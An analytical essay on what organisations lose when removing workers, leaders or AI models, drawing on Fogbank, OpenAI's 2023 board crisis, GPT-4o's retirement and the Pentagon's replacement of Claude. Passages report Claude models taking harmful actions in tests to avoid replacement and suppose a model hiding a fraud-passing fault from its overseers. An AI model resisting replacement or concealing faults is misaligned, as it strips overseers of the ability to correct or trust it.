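Measuring what a firm loses when an employee leaves is difficult because people seldom leave at random. Good workers get better offers, and failing firms lay people off. Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, dealt with this by studying about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at small German firms. The figures below come from the revised version (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) unless the text gives the earlier date.

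The deaths occurred between 1980 and 2008 in firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. The economists included only full-time workers under 65 with no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each worker who died to a living worker of the same age, sex, education and pay bracket in a firm of the same size, and compared how the two firms changed. Before the deaths, pay in the two groups of firms had moved in parallel.

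After a worker died, the firm's remaining full-time workers each earned about €187 more in the following year, a rise of roughly 0.7%, and were slightly more likely to stay. A death should not affect what the firm pays anyone else if it could hire an equally good replacement at the going wage. Firms made only 0.40 extra hires per death in the first year and 0.23 in the second, and they seem to have relied partly on keeping people who already knew the work. Colleagues in the same broad occupation as the dead worker gained €224, compared with about €152 for those in other occupations.

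The death of a manager instead lowered colleagues' pay, especially in other occupations, although these estimates are imprecise. A plausible reason is that one machinist can cover for another, but a salesperson gets less done when nobody is planning production.

The economists turned the pay rises into a replacement cost by fitting a model in which a firm can pay more to keep its workers or pay to recruit and train new ones. The implied cost of replacing a worker was between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. In employer surveys, hiring and training usually come to about one month's pay. Jäger and Heining argue that surveys leave out the raises that keep colleagues from leaving, the time a newcomer needs to pick up unwritten knowledge, and the risk that the newcomer will be a poor match.

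That wide range affects how sure an employer must be before dismissing a suspected worker. Suppose a worker on €32,000 a year may be committing a fraud that would cost the firm €100,000. By the evidence threshold p > D/H, the firm should dismiss the worker once the probability of fraud exceeds 3% if replacement costs a month's pay, 21% if it costs 65% of a year's salary, and 89% if it costs 278%.

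Replacing a worker should also cost more in a thin labour market, where few people nearby do the same job. In the model, it costs about twice as much there as in a thick market. The pay data behind this are weaker: colleagues in the same occupation gained €187 in thin markets and €122 in thick ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that specialised skills widen the gap also weakened between the two versions.

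| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Total extra pay for colleagues over five years | About €3,300 | €4,241 |
| Replacement cost in annual salaries | About 2 | 0.65 to 2.78 |
| Replacement cost if colleagues also worked longer hours | 1.34 | 0.65 |
| Extra pay after deaths in specialised jobs, thin against thick markets | €440 against €111, a statistically significant gap | No strong evidence that specialisation widens the gap |

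The 2022 summary also highlighted a fall in pay in other occupations after a skilled or specialised worker dies, a finding the 2024 summary leaves out. Both versions report that replacing workers costs far more than surveys suggest. Neither separates the effect of knowledge from other things that make workers hard to replace, such as the time it takes to find candidates. Only the deaths of workers with more than ten years at the firm had a statistically detectable effect on colleagues' pay over the full five years, which is one sign that knowledge matters.

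### Fogbank

An institution can lose knowledge without dismissing anybody. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, used on submarine-launched Trident missiles. Outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, that sits between the warhead's two stages. The US government made it in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, then ended production and dismantled the facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to keep the W76 in service for decades longer, and needed Fogbank again.

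According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment meanwhile in a small surviving pilot plant, and develop an alternative material that was easier to make.

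The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over which safety rules applied. The pilot plant lost its funding after 2003 as money went to other warheads, though some work resumed in 2004. NNSA had shelved the alternative material almost at once, because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again and because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. But a review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned NNSA that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

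In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the alternative material after all, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready.

The new Fogbank was too pure. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the modern plant made a purer product than the old one had, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal article described in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The warhead needed the impurity, so NNSA had to change the process to put it back.

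In a statement in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA maintained that it had never lost the recipe, that any complex production line is hard to start from nothing, and that retirements had made this one harder. The Center blamed poor planning at least as much as lost expertise. These explanations are compatible. A recipe can contain everything its writers thought important and still omit an impurity that nobody had reason to mention. If the original makers did not know that the impurity mattered, interviewing them before they retired would not have helped either.

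In the removal cost, T was about eight years, but the monthly loss was small for most of that time because the old warheads were still in service. The loss grew when the Navy had to replace ageing parts in warheads it had expected to swap out. The alternative material shows another way to reduce D. The warhead needed something that did Fogbank's job, so a tested alternative would have spared NNSA from relearning how to make the original.

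Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes Terrier, an AI chatbot the lab uses to search more than two million weapons documents and answer questions from them. Terrier's manager estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of records by hand. Such a tool can greatly shorten T where records exist, but it cannot recover details of an impurity that nobody recorded. The same magazine stresses mentoring for lessons that are in no manual or database.

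### Knowledge in and around an AI system

An owner who removes an AI system can lose knowledge in several ways. Some of it is in the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. More is in what users have built around the model, such as prompts refined over months, agents connected to particular databases, and programs that the model wrote and few people have read. Users may also lack the skills to do the work themselves, because they let those skills lapse or never learned them.

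A customer who changes models keeps the prompts and agents, but instructions written for one model may work badly with another. Someone then has to test and adjust them, and may no longer remember why each line is there. Pentagon staff lost workflows of this kind when they had to give up Claude in 2026. These costs are mostly part of S, the one-off cost of switching, and they grow with every workflow that people add.

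Code is harder to assess because the usual measure of who understands it relies on who wrote it. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, looked for files on GitHub that linked to the ChatGPT conversations behind them. In about three-quarters of 2,235 file-conversation pairs, at least one line of the file exactly matched code that ChatGPT had generated. They then simulated how the truck factors of 24 well-known projects would change if AI had written a share of the lines in 10% to 50% of each developer's files. The results changed measurably in most scenarios. The simulation shows how sensitive the truck factor is to the assumption that developers learn less from code they copy, but it does not test that assumption.

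Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, goes further and argues that AI has made such measures meaningless. When people wrote code by hand, they usually had to work out what it should do. Now an agent can generate a module and a developer can accept it after a careful review, a quick look or no look at all. The record names the developer as an author in each case. Wheeler argues that no reweighting can repair the measure, because the record no longer contains the information needed to distinguish these cases.

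This conclusion is too strong. A record can be consistent with full understanding or none and still be informative on average, if people who accept a lot of code in one area tend to know that area better. Wheeler offers no new data on whether they do. He does propose testing whether teams with a healthy truck factor but poor understanding of their code have trouble fixing failures that the truck factor didn't predict, as he expects. He would measure understanding directly, by asking developers to predict how a system will behave on new inputs, find where a change belongs, or explain why the design is as it is. Nobody has yet built a way to do this continuously for a whole team and system.

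AI can also help recover lost knowledge. A different model can read code that no employee understands and explain what it does, much as Terrier searches old records, which shortens T after an individual removal. It is less reliable at explaining why the code does it if the reasons were only in a conversation that nobody kept. After a class removal, no other model would be available to do this. That would be a particular problem for AI developers, whose own models write much of their code.

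### What people can no longer do

When people hand a task to a machine, experts may lose the skill through lack of practice, and beginners may never learn it. An expert who is out of practice may recover quickly, but someone who never learned has to start from the beginning, and by then there may be nobody left to teach them.

Skill affects D because people are often the fallback. Clerks screening payments by hand reduced the bank's D from £60 million to £32 million. If they fell out of practice and could prevent only a quarter of the monthly loss instead of half, D would rise to £46 million, even with the same model, contract and clerks.

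People can rely on a tool without losing the skill to work without it. Wheeler recounts two experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a randomised trial with the tools of early 2025, experienced developers took about 19% longer on familiar code when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR could not get a reliable estimate from a larger follow-up with 2026 tools, mainly because developers increasingly refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thinks the newer tools probably speed developers up, so the refusals are good evidence that developers would lose something if the tools went away. But they may still be as skilled as before, and just work more slowly without the tools.

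*Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (2026) proposes experiments that would separate these possibilities. One would test how well developers understand code over six to twelve months of working with AI. Another would interrupt their access and measure how far their productivity drops. The size of the drop would give an estimate of ℓ, the monthly loss without the system, and its duration would show whether people regain the skill once they have to use it.

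Normal output gives little warning that people have lost a skill, because the AI is supplying that skill for them. Wheeler cites controlled research from 2026 in which generated code reduced people's comprehension while conventional measures of output still looked healthy. The same research found that a suitable intervention could protect comprehension, so using AI does not inevitably cause this loss. People may also misjudge their own skill. Cury and Avelino cite work in which students who used AI to program came away with an illusion of competence, so a manager who asks staff whether they could manage without the system may get a confident but wrong answer.

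### Stored weights and the problem of trust

A model's knowledge is much easier to preserve than a person's. A worker's knowledge is lost when they die, but a developer can store a model's weights and run them again years later, and some developers have promised to keep them. Fogbank's records left out the crucial impurity, but an exact copy of a model preserves even what nobody has written down, including abilities that its makers have never noticed.

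How much this helps depends on why the model was removed. Suppose the bank retires its screening model because a rival product is cheaper. If the new model misses a type of fraud that the old one caught, the bank can run both on the same payments, find the difference and correct it. It could also go back to the old model that afternoon, so T is close to zero. The bank can do this only if it has access to the old model's weights. Most customers use a model that runs on its developer's computers, and if the developer withdraws it or a government forbids its use, they can't use the copy in the developer's archive.

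Now suppose the bank removes the model because it may have learned to let one criminal group's transfers through. A perfect copy would have the same fault, so the bank cannot use one as a replacement. If the bank trains a new model on the old model's decisions, the new model may learn to let the same transfers through.

The bank can still question the old model on an isolated computer. If the model describes a pattern that indicates fraud, analysts can test the pattern against past payments whose outcomes they know. They can safely use any answer they can check this way, and the stored weights shorten T when checking a pattern is quicker than rediscovering it. But a model that concealed a fault while it was working may also leave it out of its answers, and the analysts have no list of what it should have told them.

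An employer who has dismissed an accountant for fraud is in much the same position. The accountant still remembers everything, but the employer would be unwise to rely on their handover notes. The contrast between people and models is therefore greatest for a death or a routine retirement, and much smaller for a removal on suspicion, which is what an off switch is for.

Those who remove a party because they distrust it also have to check its past work. An employer who stops trusting an accountant has to go back through the books, and a company that stops trusting a model has to review the code the model wrote. If few people have ever read that code, the review may take longer than replacing the model.

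## Loyalty to the removed party

A school's governors may be unable to dismiss a popular head teacher because half the staff would resign in protest. This can happen even if her deputy knows the timetable, the budget and the children, and could take over on Monday. The difficulty comes from third parties who threaten to leave, protest or disobey. Some Pentagon staff did something similar in 2026, when they delayed giving up Claude. Handover notes wouldn't prevent a walkout, though they would help if the problem were lost knowledge.

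One teacher who resigns loses a salary and changes little. Thirty who resign together can close the school, though they will hesitate unless other schools nearby are hiring. The threat works only if enough people join it and have somewhere to go. It adds a third term to the removal cost:

D = S + ℓT + qR

R is what the holder loses if the third parties carry out their threat, and q is the probability that they will. Suppose replacing a chief executive would cost a firm 5, and losing most of its staff would cost another 90. With a 10% chance of a mass resignation, D is 14 (5 + 0.1 × 90). If a rival then offers jobs to the whole staff, raising that chance to 80%, D is 77 (5 + 0.8 × 90). If the suspected harm is 100, the board could act on a 14% suspicion before the offer but would need a 77% suspicion after it.

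### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that sold its products. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and investors had no vote. A majority of the six directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. The other five were the company's president, Greg Brockman, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

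Much of the sworn evidence about what followed comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought over its shift towards profit. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it became feasible only after departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

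On Friday 17 November 2023, the four other directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed that night.

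On Saturday, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it, and by his account the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

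Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Late that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. OpenAI employees then published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Early reports counted about 500 signatures from some 770 employees, and later reports counted more than 650, then more than 700, and finally around 740, mainly because people were still signing. Support rose from about two-thirds of the staff to about 96% in little more than a day.

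Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that a breakdown of trust had led to his removal and that his conduct had not required it.

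No court or investor had overruled the directors, so they had the same legal authority on Tuesday as on Friday, but in practice they could no longer use it.

### Why the staff signed

Two of the letter's best-known signatories had serious doubts about Altman, so signing it was not proof of loyalty to him. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss Altman. He said at the trial that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Someone indifferent to Altman could have signed for the same reason. Each signature also gives the next person another reason to sign, because staying becomes less attractive as more colleagues threaten to leave.

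Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI acknowledged at the trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million. That figure dates from 2026, when the company was valued at $852 billion, so it is a poor guide to what anyone stood to lose in 2023. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about his own equity. Money alone is also an odd motive for the threat, since carrying it out would have wiped out the shares that staff wanted to protect. The threat became more believable when Microsoft promised to match their pay.

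The third explanation is the board's handling of the removal. Staff complained in their letter that the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, which is harder to explain to 770 worried people than a single offence. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Much of his memo came from Murati, and he had not checked it with others it named. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, so one of the four people who voted for the removal had put q close to zero. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims,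 but the outcome did not depend on whether the directors had been right.

These explanations are hard to separate because loyalty, money and distrust of the board each gave people a reason to sign. The effect of Microsoft's offer is easier to assess, since it gave all of them somewhere to go. It also meant that if Altman had been a danger at OpenAI, he could have carried on at Microsoft with most of the same colleagues, beyond the board's reach. The offer therefore increased the damage that removing him would do and reduced the share of any harm that his removal would prevent, and both changes raise the evidence threshold.

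Toner's reported answer to the executives shows that D depends on what the holder values. The destruction of OpenAI would have been close to a total loss for an investor, while a director of a nonprofit could in principle accept it for the sake of the mission. But a mass move to Microsoft would have ended the board's control over the technology without stopping anyone from building it.

### The dismissal of General MacArthur

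On 11 April 1951, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and the occupation of Japan. MacArthur had publicly opposed Truman's policy of confining the war to Korea. The dismissal held even though polls found that roughly two-thirds of Americans sided with MacArthur. Huge crowds greeted him in New York, Congress invited him to speak, and Truman's approval rating later fell to the low twenties.

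Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway took over at once. He had led the main American army in Korea since December and had turned its retreat into an advance, so he was an effective replacement almost immediately. Truman published his reasons the same night. His most senior military advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had agreed to the dismissal beforehand, and they defended it at Senate hearings that spring. The dismissal stood even though it was delivered clumsily, with MacArthur learning of it from a news broadcast before the order reached him.

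MacArthur's admirers could do less than OpenAI's staff. Soldiers could not resign during a war, and they had no competing offer at the same pay. Civilians could march, write to Congress and vote against Truman's party the following year, which hurt the president but did not stop the army from working. R was mostly political, and much of it came long after Ridgway had taken command.

An able successor would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI had one too in Murati, who knew the company and was already running much of it, but by Monday she had signed the letter. A successor also has to be willing to serve, and the people who do the work have to accept the new leader or have no good way to refuse.

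Truman later recalled that he considered relieving MacArthur of the Korean command in August 1950 but decided against it. Ridgway was not yet in Korea. This fits the weak claim that removal comes later when it would be more disruptive, although MacArthur's defiance had also grown by the time Truman removed him in 1951.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default for 451 days. Many users protested, and some mourned the model. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying customers soon had GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

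Subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back had a weaker bargaining position than OpenAI's staff. They could cancel their subscriptions, but no rival sold GPT-4o. But giving in was easy for OpenAI, because it still had the weights and was still serving the model to outside developers through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

OpenAI was replacing a product, not responding to an emergency, so the reversal is weak evidence of what it would do if a model became dangerous. OpenAI did have some safety concerns, however. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, recounts that it had undone an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and had presented GPT-5 as less likely to foster "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could pass sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user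 had chosen. This removed GPT-4o from some of the conversations where its manner worried OpenAI most, but left it available for the rest.

The second attempt began on 29 January 2026, and this time the removal held.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to ChatGPT users | Almost none | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, released the same day | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes based on users' complaints |
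| Use of GPT-4o | Default model until that day | 0.1% of users each day |
| Outcome | Back for subscribers within days | No return to ChatGPT |

The 0.1% figure makes the group still using GPT-4o look smaller than it was. It is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom don't pay and could no longer choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was probably still hundreds of thousands of people a day.

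Wu found that posts under the hashtag #keep4o reached their highest level around the February retirement, above the August peak. OpenAI could withstand more anger by then because it had a tested replacement and most of its other customers had moved on.

Developers had longer to adjust because GPT-4o stayed in the API after February, although OpenAI dropped the version closest to the one in ChatGPT within days. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), the remaining versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, about 17 months after OpenAI first tried to retire the model.

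### What the protesters wrote

Three studies examined the protest through public posts.

| Study | Posts | Period | Main finding on attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150, in Japanese and English | 8–9 August 2025 | In 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones |
| Lai | 1,482 in English, from 381 accounts | 6–14 August 2025 | In about 27% of posts; dependence for work in about 13% |
| Wu | 61,846 in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts | August 2025 to March 2026 | Trust or an ongoing relationship in 37% of posts that gave a reason |

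The percentages are not directly comparable, because each study defined attachment differently and Wu's figure excludes posts that gave no reason. All three studies sampled people who cared enough to post, so none can show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that attachment shortens the period in which a developer or regulator can still change a model with tolerable consequences. The argument is plausible, but two days of posts aren't enough to test it. OpenAI's success six months later suggests that a developer can regain that opportunity once it has improved the replacement and most users have switched.

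In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), the way OpenAI made the change seems to have mattered as well as the loss itself. Users' rights came up in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15% of other posts, and in 52% of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Language of grief and friendship showed no such pattern. The design cannot establish cause, and 31 posts are very few, but the result suggests that notice and a period of overlap might have prevented some of the protest even if users had felt just as attached.

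In Wu's larger sample, 22,879 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and in 28% of these, users complained that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts. The checks on its reliability are unfinished and so far cover only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts, where its agreement with a human reader was moderate to good.

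### Anthropic's commitments on retiring models

Anthropic has tried to reduce what people, and possibly models, lose when it retires a model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (Anthropic, 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, staff interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it expresses about future models, though Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences.

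Anthropic gave four reasons for retiring models more gently. The first is that some Claude models, in tests where they faced replacement and had no other recourse, took harmful actions to avoid it. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, by ethical means where it could. Anthropic hopes that a gentler retirement will give models less to resist. The second and third reasons are to spare users the loss of a model they value and to keep old models available for research. The fourth, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

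In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a guide for people changing models. It did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paid users can still talk to the model, that developers can request access, and that Anthropic would publish the model's essays because it had asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and staff loved it. It has not promised the same for other models, and explains that the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number.

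Most retirements have been routine. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists eight Claude models, including Opus 3, that reached their retirement dates between January and November 2026. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That suits an orderly replacement, but it would be too long to wait if a model turned out to be dangerous.

Stored weights help in an emergency because they make it easier to undo a mistake. A developer that stops a model on suspicion and later clears it can bring it back, so users risk losing it for a month instead of for good. Stored weights also make it easier for the developer to give in to a protest.

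### Attachment as a hazard and as a loss

In 2023 Oliver Sourbut, who wrote the list of six reasons an AI system may be hard to unplug, expected emotional dependence to help protect such systems. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If developers train models on what users like, and users like warmth, people will be ready to defend the resulting models. Even a fault may win a model defenders, since users may have liked GPT-4o partly for the flattery that worried OpenAI.

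The opposing view is that these users are losing something real, and that calling them a hazard ignores that loss. Lai argues that a company which encourages people to treat a product as a companion takes on duties when it ends the relationship, such as offering archives, optional access to the old model or ways to carry part of the relationship over to a new one. A company deciding alone is likely to consider its users' distress only if they cancel subscriptions, so it may retire a harmless model too readily, or keep a harmful one too long if the attached users pay well.

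Others also weigh the models' interests. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many models, particularly older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, and that retiring them is disrespectful and bad for the alignment of later models. Newer models are less averse in the group's data, but Starlight suspects that this reflects an unhealthy adaptation to how the labs treat them. That suspicion makes the argument hard to test, because aversion and acceptance would then both be signs of a problem. What a model says about its retirement depends heavily on its training, and Anthropic cautions that the context of an interview can bias the answers. Such statements are therefore weak evidence that models have an interest at stake, but this doesn't show that they have none.

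People on both sides could support longer notice, a period of overlap and stored weights, which reduce the loss without keeping a suspect model running. They are less likely to agree about open weights. In October 2026, campaigners asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights so that others could run it, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). If OpenAI did so, users would never have to lose the model again, but neither OpenAI nor a government could recall every copy if the model later proved harmful.

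## Operational dependence: two AI withdrawals in 2026

Operational dependence is the reliance of other work on a system already in place. For example, an accounts office can't switch programs over a weekend if payroll, invoicing and tax returns all use the old program's files, because someone has to reconnect and test each of them. This is true even if the office knows of a better program and its staff can already use it and feel no loyalty to the old one. Operational dependence raises S, the one-off cost of switching, because people have to rebuild these connections, and it raises ℓ, the monthly loss, because several jobs stop when one system does.

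In 2026 the US government issued two orders that took AI models made by Anthropic out of use. The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, which had become part of its classified systems, while Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in less than seven hours, three days after releasing them. This difference fits the claim that removal comes later when dependence is greater, but the orders also differed in ways unrelated to dependence.

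### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

Anthropic was the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security requirements, in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In mid-February 2026, Claude was still the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

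Claude's role was narrower than this may suggest. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software, summarised large amounts of data, and had no connection to weapons. But one of the programs that used it was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets.

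Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the Maduro raid. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a sign that the company might cut off access. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that Michael pictured the software failing or refusing a request during the next operation. He told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about this concern, and the leadership realised that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

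Dependence on a system normally gives people a reason to keep it running. At the Pentagon it also gave them a reason to give the system up, because they feared that Anthropic could also shut it off. A buyer who expects to lose a service at the worst possible moment may prefer to give it up earlier, at a time the buyer chooses. The fear of a sudden withdrawal is then part of the harm of keeping the system, and it grows as the buyer becomes more dependent.

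Anthropic and the Pentagon were already negotiating over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed on 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop contractors from using Claude in military work. The Pentagon formalized the designation in early March, a step that Toropin (2026) called unprecedented.

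The American and Israeli war on Iran began the day after Trump's order. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays a CBS News report that the military used Claude in the war. According to Capital Brief, sources told The Washington Post that Claude was still part of Maven, which was helping to find and rank targets in real time. The order allowed this because the six-month period had barely started, but it left the Pentagon fighting a war with a product it had just declared a risk.

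### Seven months of removal

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine estimated that it would take minutes. Reworking everything that people had built around Claude was slower.

A Reuters investigation carried by Air Force Times, based largely on anonymous interviews, describes this work. Maven used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. One official said staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's searches by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

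Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. On 17 March the Pentagon's head of digital technology and AI, Cameron Stanley, said that staff would need over a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

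The whole removal took less time than Saunders had allowed for certification alone. The Pentagon may have hurried the approvals, or his figure may describe a kind of system that few offices had. Either way, anyone who had used 18 months to estimate D in March would have greatly overestimated it. An organisation that makes such an overestimate might never order the removal.

Users also had to learn what mistakes the new models make. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers to check. Lauren Kahn worried that users would trust the replacement too readily early in the transition, and Scientific American pointed out that they might look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Users are still learning these mistakes after the replacement is running, when a project manager might already have marked the job complete.

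Some people delayed removing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of a federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. Most of the resistance was quiet, and one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

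As of 8 June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He didn't say whether the percentage measured programs, users, the amount of work or something else. If offices moved their simplest tasks first, the last tenth would have taken more than a tenth of the effort.

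The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's story, the Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August but was late because Claude was part of several systems. The article gives the delay as about two months, but the BBC's report came only five weeks after the end of August.

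Michael had also said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", which seems to conflict with a late finish caused by Claude's use in so many systems. Both accounts can be right if Maven moved before the deadline and the delay arose elsewhere. Parts of Maven may also have moved at different times. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel told Janes, a defence publisher, that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Tech Times described the testing of replacements more than two months later. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had some reason to make the change sound quick.

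He was more critical of how the Pentagon had got into this position. He said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", and would have been even without the dispute, since that model might have fallen behind its rivals. The Pentagon now buys from several companies. OpenAI, one of the replacements, first accepted the Pentagon's terms and then, after a backlash, added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had sought in the dispute, according to Scientific American.

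### What the phase-out saved

The Pentagon's removal cost had a large S, which included Palantir's rebuilding work, the security approvals and the time staff spent remaking their workflows. T was several months for many systems. If the Pentagon had stopped using Claude on 27 February, it would also have lost ℓ in each of those months, at the start of a war.

The phase-out avoided much of that loss by letting offices keep Claude until a replacement worked. It also exposed the Pentagon to whatever danger Claude posed during those extra months. A phase-out is better than an immediate shutdown when a month of using the system is expected to do less harm than a month without it.

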